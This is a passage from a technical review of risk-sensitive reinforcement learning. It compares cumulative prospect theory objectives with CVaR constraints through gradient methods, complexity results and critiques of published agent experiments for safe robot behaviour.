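The standard policy gradient method, REINFORCE, avoids this problem because it uses the known probability with which the policy chose each action. After every episode it makes the actions taken more likely in proportion to the return. Lepel and Barakat show that the same method works for CPT if a different number replaces the return:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(R) \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\right].$$

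Here $J$ is the CPT value, $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $k$ given the history so far, and $\phi(R)$ is the marginal value of the episode:

$$\phi(R) = \int_0^{v^+(R)} (w^+)'\big(P(v^+ > z)\big)\,dz - \int_0^{v^-(R)} (w^-)'\big(P(v^- > z)\big)\,dz.$$

The marginal value of a return is the rate at which the policy's CPT value changes as episodes with that return become more common and neutral ones rarer. It depends on the slope of the weighting curve, because a small change in probability changes the weight by that change times the slope.

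We can calculate the marginal value for the five episodes used earlier to illustrate the CPT estimate, with returns of −100, −20, 0, 10 and 50. The loss of 20 has a magnitude of 31.4 on the value function. Two of the five episodes are at least this bad, so we multiply this magnitude by the slope of the loss curve at 40%, which is 0.626, and the marginal value is −19.7. For the loss of 100, we also multiply the first 31.4 units by 0.626. The remaining 98.1 units occur in only one of the five episodes, so we multiply them by the slope at 20%, which is 0.762.

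| Return | Value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −129.5 | −94.4 |
| −20 | −31.4 | −19.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 31.3 | 18.8 |

The slopes here, at probabilities of 20% and 40%, are all below 1. At a probability of 0.1%, the slope of the loss curve is 5.7, so an episode with such a rare loss would influence training much more strongly.

Each update of the algorithm has four steps:

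1. Run one group of $m$ episodes and a separate group of $n$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Convert the returns of the second group into gains and losses, and sort them.
3. Use the sorted list to calculate the marginal value of each episode in the first group.
4. Multiply each marginal value by the gradient of the log-probabilities of that episode's actions, average the products, and move the parameters in that direction.

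Unlike REINFORCE, the method needs a second group of episodes and a sorting step. In their experiments, Lepel and Barakat avoid the second group by using the same episodes for both purposes.

The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to estimate the gradient to within $\varepsilon$, and this bound grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Reaching a policy whose gradient is at most $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, or about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes in total, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many episodes.

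Such a policy is only near-stationary, meaning that small changes to it hardly affect the CPT value, so it could still be much worse than the best policy. In a traffic task, the algorithm sometimes settled on a poor route. Lepel and Barakat had to add a bonus for random actions and, on the larger map, begin training with the average return. Whether near-stationary CPT policies are ever guaranteed to be near the best one is an open question.

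Soumen Pachal and colleagues (2025) developed a newer method for distortion measures that uses second derivatives as well as slopes. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, and the policies it finds satisfy a stricter test, which rules out many points where the slope is zero but a better policy lies nearby. The result covers weighting curves but not CPT's value function and reference point.

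Lepel and Barakat compared their policy gradient algorithm with the perturbation method on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. The agent starts in a corner and is penalised for each step until it reaches a diagonal line of exits. The exits have the same average reward but different risks, and the safest is in the middle. The researchers tuned the step sizes of both methods and ran each one ten times. The perturbation method did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient's performance hardly changed. This matches the theoretical prediction, but the largest grid has only 81 cells with four actions each, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the methods would perform with large neural networks.

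### What smoothing the weights removes

These guarantees do not cover the curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, because those curves are infinitely steep at probabilities of 0 and 1. The algorithm can require the slope at either point. If every episode is a loss, as when the robot always takes the detour, it uses the slope at 1. It uses the slope at 0 whenever an episode in the first group is worse than every episode in the second, which happens in about half of all updates if the two groups are of equal size and losses are continuous.

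Lepel and Barakat therefore propose cutting off both ends of the curve and stretching the rest to fit:

$$w_s(p) = \frac{w\big(s + (1-2s)p\big) - w(s)}{w(1-s) - w(s)}.$$

The designer chooses the cut-off $s$, a small probability. The smoothed curve has a finite slope everywhere, which limits how much it can overweight rare events. The next table gives the largest factor by which the smoothed 1992 loss curve can multiply the probability of a rare disaster.

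| Cut-off $s$ | Largest overweighting of a rare loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 |
| 0.01% | 12 |
| One in a million | 50 |
| No smoothing | Unlimited |

CVaR at 5% multiplies the weight of the worst 5% of outcomes by 20. The smoothed curve can exceed that factor only if its cut-off is below about 1 in 52,000. With a cut-off of 1%, it multiplies the weight of a one-in-a-million catastrophe by 2.8, compared with 72 without smoothing.

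A smaller cut-off preserves more of the overweighting but weakens the guarantee that training will converge. The required size of the sorted group grows with the square of the curve's greatest curvature, so lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.01% makes the required group more than 100,000 times larger. The bound is probably pessimistic, as the similar bound for estimating CPT was. Still, a designer who wants CPT because it overweights catastrophes has to give up either most of that overweighting or a useful convergence guarantee.

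### Gradients that use only the tail

Aviv Tamar and colleagues published a sampled gradient for CVaR in 2015. It is easy to derive from the formula with the reserve $t$. At the best reserve, a small change in $t$ makes no difference, so only the policy's effect on the overrun remains:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(C - t)^+ \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)\right].$$

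The CVaR gradient is REINFORCE with the overrun (the cost above the reserve) divided by $\alpha$ in place of the return. For the same five episodes and a tail fraction of 50%, the best reserve is 0. The episode that cost 100 gets a weight of 200, the one that cost 20 gets 40, and the other three get 0. With a tail fraction of 5%, only about 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 affect the gradient, and the other 950 only help to locate the quantile.

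The gradient can also vanish while the policy is still bad. Suppose a new robot pushes through the blocked corridor on half of its trips. A quarter of its episodes then cost 100, so the worst 5% all cost 100, and the CVaR stays at 100 until the robot pushes through on fewer than 10% of trips. Until then the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the policy toward the detour, which would lower the CVaR to 45.

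At a tail fraction of 80%, the CVaR falls steadily as the robot uses the detour more often, so a designer can start with a wide tail and narrow it during training. A spectral measure that mixes CVaR with the average cost would also work, because the detour's average cost is 5 units lower at every stage.

Since a fixed reserve and an augmented state turn CVaR into an average-cost problem, the designer can also hand it to any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Lepel and Barakat cite a paper by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues (2025) that gives such a reduction for all optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form

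$$\min_t \left\{ t + \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(C - t)\big] \right\}.$$

The formula gives CVaR when $\psi(x) = \max(x, 0)/\alpha$, entropic risk when $\psi(x) = (e^{\theta x} - 1)/\theta$, and mean-variance when $\psi(x) = x + \theta x^2$. CPT with its fitted curves does not have this form, so ordinary algorithms can't optimise it in this way.

### Training under a CVaR ceiling

Kim and colleagues divide methods for risk constraints into two groups. Lagrangian methods use the penalty with an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$, while primal methods solve a small constrained problem around the current policy at each update. Kim and colleagues report that earlier methods of both kinds guarantee a local optimum at best.

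The corridor with a ceiling of 60 at a tail fraction of 80% shows how a Lagrangian method can go wrong. For a given multiplier, the method looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{80\%}(C) - 60\big).$$

The best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is to push through every time if $\lambda$ is below 0.23, and to take the detour every time if it is higher. The best permitted policy, which pushes through on 60% of trips, is not optimal for any multiplier. A method that finds the best policy for each multiplier would therefore keep switching between the two routes. If it chooses pushing through in 86% of its updates, the CVaR averages 60 over training. But a robot that pushes through on 86% of trips has a CVaR of 61.6, which exceeds the ceiling.

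Fixing the reserve removes the difficulty, because the constraint then limits an ordinary average. With a reserve of 45, the robot can push through on 44% of trips and earns 7.7. With a reserve of 0, it can push through on 60% and earns 8.4, which is the true optimum.

Kim and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that trains a policy for each candidate set of reserves. While a policy stays within its risk limits, the updates raise its reward, and when it exceeds one, they lower the risk. The algorithm also maintains a probability distribution over the candidates and shifts it towards those whose policies get the most reward within the limits. Searching every candidate is easy for a single CVaR, which has one reserve, but a spectral measure with 20 levels has 19 reserves. With ten possible values for each, there are nearly 7 million ordered combinations.

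The method provably converges to an optimum, apparently the first such result for risk constraints. The proof requires a finite number of augmented states and actions, and at least one policy that keeps risk below every limit by some margin. It doesn't extend to neural networks, so a trained network still has to be tested against its risk limits.

### How hard the exact problems are

Even a designer who knows all the environment's probabilities may be unable to calculate the best policy. Prashanth and colleagues cite a proof by Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis that finding the best mean-variance policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

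A small example suggests why minimising variance is computationally hard. Half of a robot's trips end at once with a fault that costs 1,000, and on the others it can accept or refuse each of a series of jobs with different costs. To bring the variance of a trip's total cost to zero, it has to find jobs that cost exactly 1,000 in total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

The augmented state doesn't remove the difficulty, because the number of possible totals can double at every step. With costs of 1, 2, 4 and so on, 30 optional jobs have over a billion possible totals. The exact method for CVaR also tracks the total so far, so it can face the same growth. Rounding the costs usually keeps the number of totals manageable. If an episode has 200 steps and each costs a whole number from 0 to 10, there are only 2,001 possible totals.

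Worst-case criteria are often easier. To minimise the worst outcome, an algorithm works backwards and assumes the worst possible next state at every step, so it needs no probabilities or running record. A robust Markov decision process also has a Bellman equation if the opponent can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action:

$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \Big\{ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

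If model uncertainty is linked across states, for example because one unknown friction coefficient affects every corridor, this equation is too pessimistic and solving the problem exactly is NP-hard in general.

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm for CPT that stops with a result of known accuracy. It covers problems in which the agent receives a single reward that depends on its final state. The best policy in these problems may have to randomise, but it needs no memory because there is no running total to remember.

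A policy's CPT value depends only on the probabilities it gives to the possible final rewards. The achievable combinations of probabilities form a solid with flat sides. The algorithm approximates this solid, divides the space into small cubes, and evaluates CPT at one point in each cube that overlaps the solid. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of different rewards. Brihaye and colleagues show that CPT lacks the properties that make such searches fast, but they don't prove that exponential time is necessary.

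The exponential growth matters even in small problems. With five possible rewards, a largest value of 1, weighting curves no steeper than 1 and a target accuracy of 0.01, the division produces about $3 \times 10^{20}$ cubes. Brihaye and colleagues recommend a search that skips unpromising regions but leave its implementation to future work. Their proof assumes weighting curves with bounded slopes, which excludes the 1992 curves they list as standard. The same argument would probably work for those curves with a much finer division.

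CVaR is far easier to optimise in the same setting. For a fixed reserve, the objective is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy can be found by solving a linear program, which computers do quickly even with many thousands of variables. The best reserve is one of the possible final costs. For a robot whose episodes can end with any whole-number cost from 0 to 100, the designer can find the lowest CVaR by solving 101 linear programs, one for each possible cost. Adding a CVaR ceiling to a reward objective adds only one linear condition to each program.

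## Experiments that train agents on CPT and on CVaR

Exact methods for CPT and CVaR work only on small problems. A neural network trained on either criterion may end up far from the best policy, so we need experiments to learn how such agents behave. Few experiments include both criteria. Lepel and Barakat trained a CPT agent in bandits, where it took the worse gamble, and compared two ways of training for CPT on grids. They trained no CVaR agent in either setting.

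### A robot crossing a crowd

The most direct comparison dates from 2021, when Markowitz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a space full of moving pedestrians. The goal is 10 metres away. At each step the robot stands still or moves in one of eight directions at one of four speeds. The pedestrians don't react to the robot, so it has to do all the avoiding. An episode ends when the robot arrives, hits someone or runs out of time. The return is

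$$R = f - 0.02\,T,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the distance covered and $T$ is the number of steps. A crossing at full speed takes about 10 steps, so the best possible return is about 0.8.

The researchers first trained a network on average return with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They then froze every layer except the last, reset that layer to random values, and retrained it separately for average return, for the CPT value, and for CVaR over the worst 25% of episodes. They chose 25% instead of the usual 5% so that the CVaR agent would perform well over more of the distribution. They retrained the layer with the perturbation method of Prashanth and colleagues, using 1,500 updates for each objective.

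They tested each agent in 5,000 episodes with 10 pedestrians, as in training, and again with 11 to 15.

| Test | Result | Trained on average return | Trained on CPT | Trained on CVaR at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pedestrians | Reached the goal without a collision | 29.4% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 10 pedestrians | Average return | 0.418 | 0.432 | 0.262 |
| 10 pedestrians | 1% quantile of return | −0.172 | −0.085 | −0.029 |
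| 11 to 15 pedestrians | Reached the goal without a collision | 18.8% | 24.0% | 1.8% |
| 11 to 15 pedestrians | Average return | 0.358 | 0.375 | 0.239 |
| 11 to 15 pedestrians | 1% quantile of return | −0.066 | −0.123 | −0.020 |

With 10 pedestrians, the CPT agent moved a little more slowly than the average-return agent, got further before colliding, and had a better 1% quantile. The CVaR agent had the best 1% quantile but almost never reached its destination. Markowitz and colleagues concluded that CPT made bad outcomes rarer while only slightly worsening the best ones, and that the CVaR agent did worse than the others except at the very bottom of the distribution.

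In the denser crowd, the CPT agent still arrived more often than the average-return agent, but its 1% quantile was now worse. The paper describes the differences between the two agents as "preserved" in this harder test, which is true of the averages but not of the tail. The reversal in the tail may not be reliable either, because only about 50 of the 5,000 episodes lie below a 1% quantile and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

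### No penalty for hitting a pedestrian

The return contains no explicit penalty for a collision. Markowitz and colleagues reasoned that a collision ends the episode, so the robot loses the chance of further progress. But a robot that moves at full speed into a pedestrian on its first step still gets 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08, which is above the 1% quantile for all three agents. To get a return of −0.172, a robot has to waste time, for example by spending almost nine steps without making progress. The low tail of the return therefore consists mostly of episodes in which the robot hesitated, and episodes that end in a collision can have much higher returns.

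This probably explains why, in the table, adding pedestrians improved the average-return agent's 1% quantile from −0.172 to −0.066 even though the agent reached the goal much less often. The extra pedestrians presumably ended some of its slowest episodes sooner.

The CVaR agent's episodes lasted 8.6 steps on average, which is shorter than a full crossing, so many of them must have ended in a collision. The training objective gave the agent little incentive to avoid collisions. It would have had a strong incentive if the researchers had counted collisions as a separate cost and trained it to lower the CVaR of that cost. Its 2.8% success rate is therefore weak evidence against CVaR as a safety criterion.

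The agent also used CVaR as its only objective. Three quarters of its episodes had no effect on that objective, so it gained nothing by turning a mediocre episode into a successful crossing. An agent that maximises average return under a CVaR ceiling benefits from every successful crossing.

### A reference point that pays for progress

Markowitz and colleagues built the CPT agent's reference point by hand. They wanted to avoid rewarding the robot for a quick collision, which keeps the time penalty small, so they let the reference point fall as the robot got further:

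$$x_0 = 0.5 - 0.3f.$$

Subtracting this from the return gives the gain or loss that the CPT agent was trained on:

$$R - x_0 = 1.3f - 0.02\,T - 0.5.$$

This is the same as fixing the reference point at 0.5 and increasing the robot's reward for progress by 30%. The CPT agent therefore differed from the other two in its trade-off between distance and time as well as in its attitude to risk. A larger reward for distance would by itself favour a slower robot that gets further, which is what the researchers observed. They could have separated the two effects by training another average-return agent with the same 30% bonus.

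The retraining method is another source of doubt. It changes only the last layer, which has about 17,000 weights, roughly 1% of the network, and the frozen layers had learned features useful for average return. The perturbation method is also noisy with this many weights, although the researchers reduced the noise by averaging several estimates before each update. Training on CVaR is noisier still because it uses only a quarter of the episodes.

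The average-return agent had an average return of 0.418, lower than the CPT agent's 0.432. This suggests that training was imperfect, because the CPT agent could not have done better if retraining had found the best last layer for average return. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, and a second run with a different random seed might have reversed the order.

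### Agents that learn more from their worst episodes

In slides about the crowd experiment, Markowitz (2021) listed more robust training, other objectives and more realistic environments as next steps. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, then replaced the perturbation method with a policy gradient that trains the whole network. Their algorithm sorts each batch of 30 episodes by return and scales an episode's influence by the slope of a weighting curve at its rank. The objective is

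$$J = \int u(r)\; d\,w\big(P(R \le r)\big),$$

where $u$ is the utility of a return and the single curve $w$ weights returns from the worst upwards. The CPT value needs two such integrals, one for losses and one for gains. Unlike CPT's weights, those from a single curve always add up to 1. If $u$ leaves returns unchanged and $w$ is concave, the objective corresponds to a coherent distortion measure.

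The researchers compared four objectives: average return, the full CPT value, and a pessimistic and an optimistic version of a curve that Wang proposed in 2000,

$$w(p) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \eta\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The pessimistic version has $\eta = 0.5$, which makes the curve concave.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each contact with a hazard lowered the return by a fixed amount. Five networks were trained for each objective, and each network was tested in 1,000 episodes. The table leaves out the optimistic agent, which had the lowest scores.

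| Task | Measured by | Trained on average return | Trained on CPT | Trained on the pessimistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | Average return | 15.6 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Reaching goals | CPT value | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Pressing buttons | Average return | 11.5 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Pressing buttons | CPT value | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Pushing a box | Average return | 4.1 | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Pushing a box | CPT value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

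On these tasks, the pessimistic agents, which were trained on the coherent objective, had a higher CPT value than the agents trained to maximise CPT value. They also had a higher average return than the agents trained to maximise average return.

The results are therefore better evidence of which objective is easy to learn from than of which policy each objective ranks highest. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that weighting bad episodes more heavily keeps the agent's behaviour varied for longer, so training is less likely to settle on a poor policy. This weighting also focuses each update on the situations the agent handles worst.

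CPT also gives bad episodes extra weight. With the parameters used in this experiment, the worst 5% of episodes get a weight of 13.2% under CPT if they are losses, compared with 12.6% under the pessimistic curve. But the best 5% get 11.1% under CPT if they are gains, and only 1.6% under the pessimistic curve. The researchers observed that agents trained on their best episodes neglect most other situations, so the inflated weight of rare gains may make CPT harder to train, besides making long shots attractive.

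The CPT agents had some disadvantages, however. The reference point was a return of 10 on every task, although average returns were about 4 on the box-pushing task and 15 on another. Most box-pushing episodes were therefore probably losses, and CPT tends to be risk seeking for losses. The paper's appendix also assigns the exponent 0.61 to losses and 0.69 to gains, the reverse of the 1992 estimates, though this makes little difference to the weights.

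The objective can represent CVaR, but the researchers trained no CVaR agent. In a further test, which had no CPT agent, they capped average cost at half that of an agent that ignores hazards. The pessimistic agents earned more reward at that cost than three other constrained algorithms in all six environments.

The researchers also found that setting $\eta$ too high reduced the return, because the agent then gave too little weight to good outcomes. This may partly explain CVaR's problems in the crowd, where the best three quarters of episodes had no weight. A mixture of CVaR and average return would avoid this problem and still be coherent.

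### Distorting the choice of action

Earlier work keeps the reward unchanged and alters how the agent picks an action. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict any quantile of an action's return, and used it to study risk-sensitive policies in Atari games. The agent draws random positions $\tau$ between 0 and 1, averages each action's predicted quantiles at those positions, and picks the action with the highest average. For CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$, it replaces $\tau$ with $\alpha\tau$, so every draw comes from the worst $\alpha$ share of returns.

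The CPT version of this method, usually called CPW, uses CPT's weighting curve but not its value function or reference point. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) describes CPW as neither risk averse nor risk seeking overall, while CVaR is always risk averse. The agent reapplies its criterion at each step, so it can depart from its earlier plans. Game scores are a poor measure of safety because a low score harms nobody.

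*Noise Distribution Decomposition based Multi-Agent Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the Tversky-Kahneman curve beside CVaR's $\alpha\tau$ as another way to change $\tau$. But that curve converts probabilities into weights, and changing the positions of the draws requires its inverse. Because the curve rises steeply from 0, using it directly moves the draws away from the worst outcomes. With the exponent 0.69, an agent that used the formula as printed would take only 0.13% of its draws from the worst 1% of returns, whereas CPT would give those returns a weight of 4.0% if they were losses.

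Wang's curve has the same reversal. A positive $\eta$ makes it pessimistic when Markowitz and colleagues apply it to probabilities, but risk seeking when *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* applies it to positions. Before treating a CPW result as evidence about CPT, we would need to check whether the experimenters applied the curve to probabilities or to positions.

### CPT agents without a CVaR rival

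Two other projects compare CPT agents only with agents that ignore risk. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* tested two CPT algorithms against Q-learning, which minimised average discounted cost. The agent crosses a grid with four obstacles that cost 10, 20, 30 and 40, while every other cell costs 1. Each move has a 10% chance of going astray. The table shows averages over 100 test paths for each algorithm.

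| Algorithm | Visits to the obstacle that costs 10 | Total cost of all obstacle visits |
|---|---|---|
| CPT-SARSA | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| CPT-Actor-Critic | 1.87 | 64 |
| Q-learning | 29.82 | 491 |

These differences are too large to be a fair measure of CPT. The Q-learning agent had evidently not learned the task, because it entered a cost-10 cell about thirty times on one path. An agent that minimises average cost has no reason to do that when most cells cost 1.

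The CPT algorithms also had an unusual advantage in training. At every step they sampled the chosen action many times from the same state, then continued from the lowest-cost resulting state. This let them avoid most of the moves that went astray, which a real robot can't do. If the researchers generated the test paths in the same way, this alone could explain much of the result. Loss aversion played no part, because the algorithms applied the curves for gains to every positive cost and included no loss multiplier.

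The other project, Adjei's thesis at Western University in Canada, *Safety Considerations In Complex Environments With Reinforcement Learning*, tests CPT in continuous control. Adjei modified the Twin Delayed Actor-Critic algorithm by putting CPT into the critic, which estimates how good an action is. Adjei reports safer decisions, judged by average reward, and faster stabilisation than with risk-neutral algorithms, but also that the weighting parameters needed calibration because too much emphasis on early failures made the agent overly conservative.

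In these tests, the same action in the same state always led to the same next state. CPT's weighting curve leaves an outcome that is certain unchanged, so it could only respond to randomness from other sources, such as the agent's own exploration. Average reward is also a poor measure of rare failures. The experiment may support CPT as an aid to training, but it does not test how CPT handles dangerous chance events.

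### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on severe outcomes mostly use CVaR. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to maximise its average reward, whereas the researchers emphasised the worst outcomes. They used prompts with different amounts of negative or toxic text. They report that their models avoided risk on the toxic prompts and did better than the standard method over all prompts. As in Safety Gym, training on bad cases apparently improved the average too.

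Limits on average harm allow very safe answers to offset a few very harmful ones. To address this, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that takes CVaR's tail fraction as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is without retraining. One such model could offer a range of trade-offs between usefulness and severe harm.

*BCPPO* (2026) reports trade-offs of this kind for reinforcement learning with a cost constraint, plotting average reward against CVaR over five training runs with 95% confidence intervals. To test whether their penalty for uncertain costs affects training as intended, the researchers copied a trained agent, gave both copies the same data, and applied the penalty to only one during a single update. The penalty made the agent slightly less likely to take the actions it was meant to discourage (rank correlation −0.119). The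 researchers note that this doesn't prove that the final policy has a lower CVaR. A similar test in the crowd experiment could have separated the effect of CPT from luck in training.

None of these three projects appears to include a CPT agent. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) uses CPT to model the people whose preferences a robot learns from, and describes CVaR as a way to make the robot's planner sensitive to risk.

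### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a comparison, at matched average return, between an agent trained on a CPT objective and one trained to maximize average return under a ceiling on CVaR. Matching is essential because almost any agent can improve its tail by accomplishing less. In the crowd experiment, the CVaR agent's average return was 0.17 lower than the CPT agent's, so the difference between their tails reflects both the criterion and how much each agent accomplished.

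A fair experiment would record harm separately from reward and give both sets of agents the same network, training data and tuning effort. It would train one set with different CVaR ceilings and the other with different CPT reference points and loss multipliers. Plotting average return against the CVaR of harm, as in *BCPPO*, would show how much harm each set causes at equal average return. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a suitable way to estimate the CVaR of cost, by averaging the upper quantiles that a network predicts.

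The agents shouldn't be compared on CVaR alone, since one set trains on it directly. The designer should also count catastrophes, and include both rare and likely ones, because CPT overweights rare outcomes and underweights likely ones. A third set of agents, trained on a mixture of average return and CVaR with no limit on CVaR, would help to show whether any advantage came from the risk measure or from using it as a constraint.

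The test would need many more episodes than the crowd experiment had. Suppose one policy causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of episodes and another in 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the designer needs about 47,000 episodes for each policy. In 5,000 episodes, the policies would cause 5 and 2.5 catastrophes on average, which is too small a difference to tell them apart.

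## Whether CPT offers a safety benefit that CVaR constraints lack

Without a fair experiment, the case for CPT rests on arguments. Most of them start from something CVaR alone can't do, so each has to be tested against a stronger alternative, an agent that maximises expected return while keeping the CVaR of harm within a set limit.

### Indifference to success

CPT gives weight to the whole distribution of returns, whereas an agent that maximises only CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. If two policies both return 0 in their worst 5% of episodes, and in the rest one returns 10 and the other 100, a CPT agent prefers the second, while an agent that maximises only CVaR at the 5% level is indifferent between them.

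In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a related problem that they call "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, an agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard appears in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The average loss to the guard over all crossings is 6.4 points, so the short route has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the average loss is about 76 points, so an agent that maximises CVaR should take a longer route around the zone.

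The standard training method for CVaR never found that route. As many as 90% of its episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and had the same low return, so the worst 5% contained no better episodes to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck this way almost permanently. If the worst quarter of returns are identical and each batch has 400 episodes, training at a tail fraction of 5% has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million updates.

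The policy with the best CVaR does reach the target, so the maze doesn't show that CVaR is a bad criterion. The remedy was a training algorithm that starts with a tail fraction of 100% and gradually narrows it, while sampling more episodes with difficult conditions, such as a guard. It had a higher CVaR and a higher average return than the standard method in the maze, in simulated driving and in computer server allocation.

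The two policies that return 10 and 100 reveal a fault in CVaR only when it is the whole objective. If the agent maximises expected return under a CVaR ceiling, every successful episode counts towards the objective. The same is true of a weighted sum of average return and CVaR, which is coherent.

A defender of CPT could reply that a ceiling on CVaR also makes the agent indifferent to increases in harm that stay below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 60, the agent would let the CVaR of harm rise from 10 to 59 for a tiny increase in reward. This is a weakness, but the designer can correct it by also penalizing the agent for average harm.

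The training trap can also occur under a CVaR constraint. In the blocked corridor, CVaR can have a slope of zero when the tail is narrow. Raising the penalty multiplier then has no effect, while the reward for prompt delivery trains the robot to go further into the corridor. The remedy is again to begin training with a wide tail.

### Weight on the rarest disasters

A designer who wants to give the rarest disasters more weight can do so without CPT. CVaR multiplies the probability of a disaster by at most $1/\alpha$, a limit that CPT's fitted curve doesn't have, but the designer can raise this limit by lowering the tail fraction $\alpha$. Another option is the proportional hazards transform, which is coherent, has no limit either, and never underweights a likely disaster.

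Lowering the tail fraction makes CVaR harder to estimate and audit. CPT has the same problem, because most of the extra weight it gives to a disaster disappears when a designer estimates it from samples that rarely contain that disaster.

Lepel and Barakat illustrate how CPT inflates small probabilities with a grid in which the agent seeks a goal with a reward of 50,000. One cell on the way gives a reward of 1,000,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise a penalty of 1,000. Their CPT agent was more inclined to enter that cell than an agent with an exponential utility, which they attribute partly to probability weighting. But a visit to the cell yields 9,010 on average, so an agent that maximises average return would go there as well. With their value function, a CPT agent would favour the visit even without probability weighting. The example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting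 curve. Its rare event is also a large gain, whereas a safety argument would need a similar experiment with a rare disaster.

### A reference point as an acceptable level of harm

Safety standards often tolerate some harm, such as a few scrapes per month. A designer using CPT can set the reference point at that level, so that loss aversion applies to anything worse.

However, a reference point marks a level without enforcing it. Suppose the acceptable cost is 10, and a policy costs nothing in 97% of episodes and 60 in the other 3%. Relative to the reference point, that is a likely gain of 10 and an unlikely loss of 50:

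$$0.840 \times 10^{0.88} - 0.081 \times 2.25 \times 50^{0.88} = 0.7.$$

The CPT value is positive, so the agent prefers this policy to one that always costs exactly the acceptable amount. Many people would share that preference, because the average cost is only 1.8. But someone who set 10 as a limit on harm probably did not mean for low-cost episodes to offset episodes that cost six times the limit. A ceiling of 10 on CVaR at 5% excludes the policy, whose CVaR is 36.

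The best argument for CPT here is that a reference point has a graded effect, while a ceiling of 10 sharply separates a cost of 9.9 from one of 10.1. But a designer can get a graded response without CPT by penalising the agent for every unit of cost above 10. Unlike CPT's value function, this penalty doesn't flatten out as the overrun grows.

### Separate attitudes to gains and losses

Lepel and Barakat stress that CPT, unlike a distortion measure, can combine any attitude to gains with any attitude to losses.

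Safety may require an agent to be cautious about harm and relaxed about reward, which is possible without this freedom if harm is kept in a separate total. A CVaR ceiling on that total makes the agent cautious about harm, while the agent can still be neutral or even optimistic about risk to its reward.

Benefit and harm are harder to total separately when the same quantity is a benefit above some level and a harm below it. A pensioner's monthly income is an example, if anything under 1,000 means going without food. An agent that manages the pension should treat a shortfall as worse than an equal surplus is good. Loss aversion expresses this, but so does the average income minus a penalty for the average shortfall, which needs neither probability weighting nor a curved value function. Only CPT switches to risk seeking when every option is a loss, and no safety requirement seems to call for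 that. The nearest case is a gamble to avoid certain ruin, which an agent that maximises average reward already takes when it is worth taking.

In their pain treatment example, Lepel and Barakat also expect the CPT agent to move away from opioids as the risk of dependency grows, because CPT overweights rare catastrophes. But the overweighting fades as a risk becomes more likely, just when the agent should become more careful. A doctor could get the intended behaviour more directly by capping the risk of dependency.

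### Serving people who weigh risk this way

The most distinctive argument for CPT is that an agent should treat risk the way the people it serves do, which was the original aim of Prashanth and colleagues.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates why attitudes to risk matter to users. In one example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations and they have a 50% chance of getting in, while the mediocre one is certain to have a table. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that maximised average enjoyment would disappoint Kate, even if it knew her tastes and the odds perfectly.

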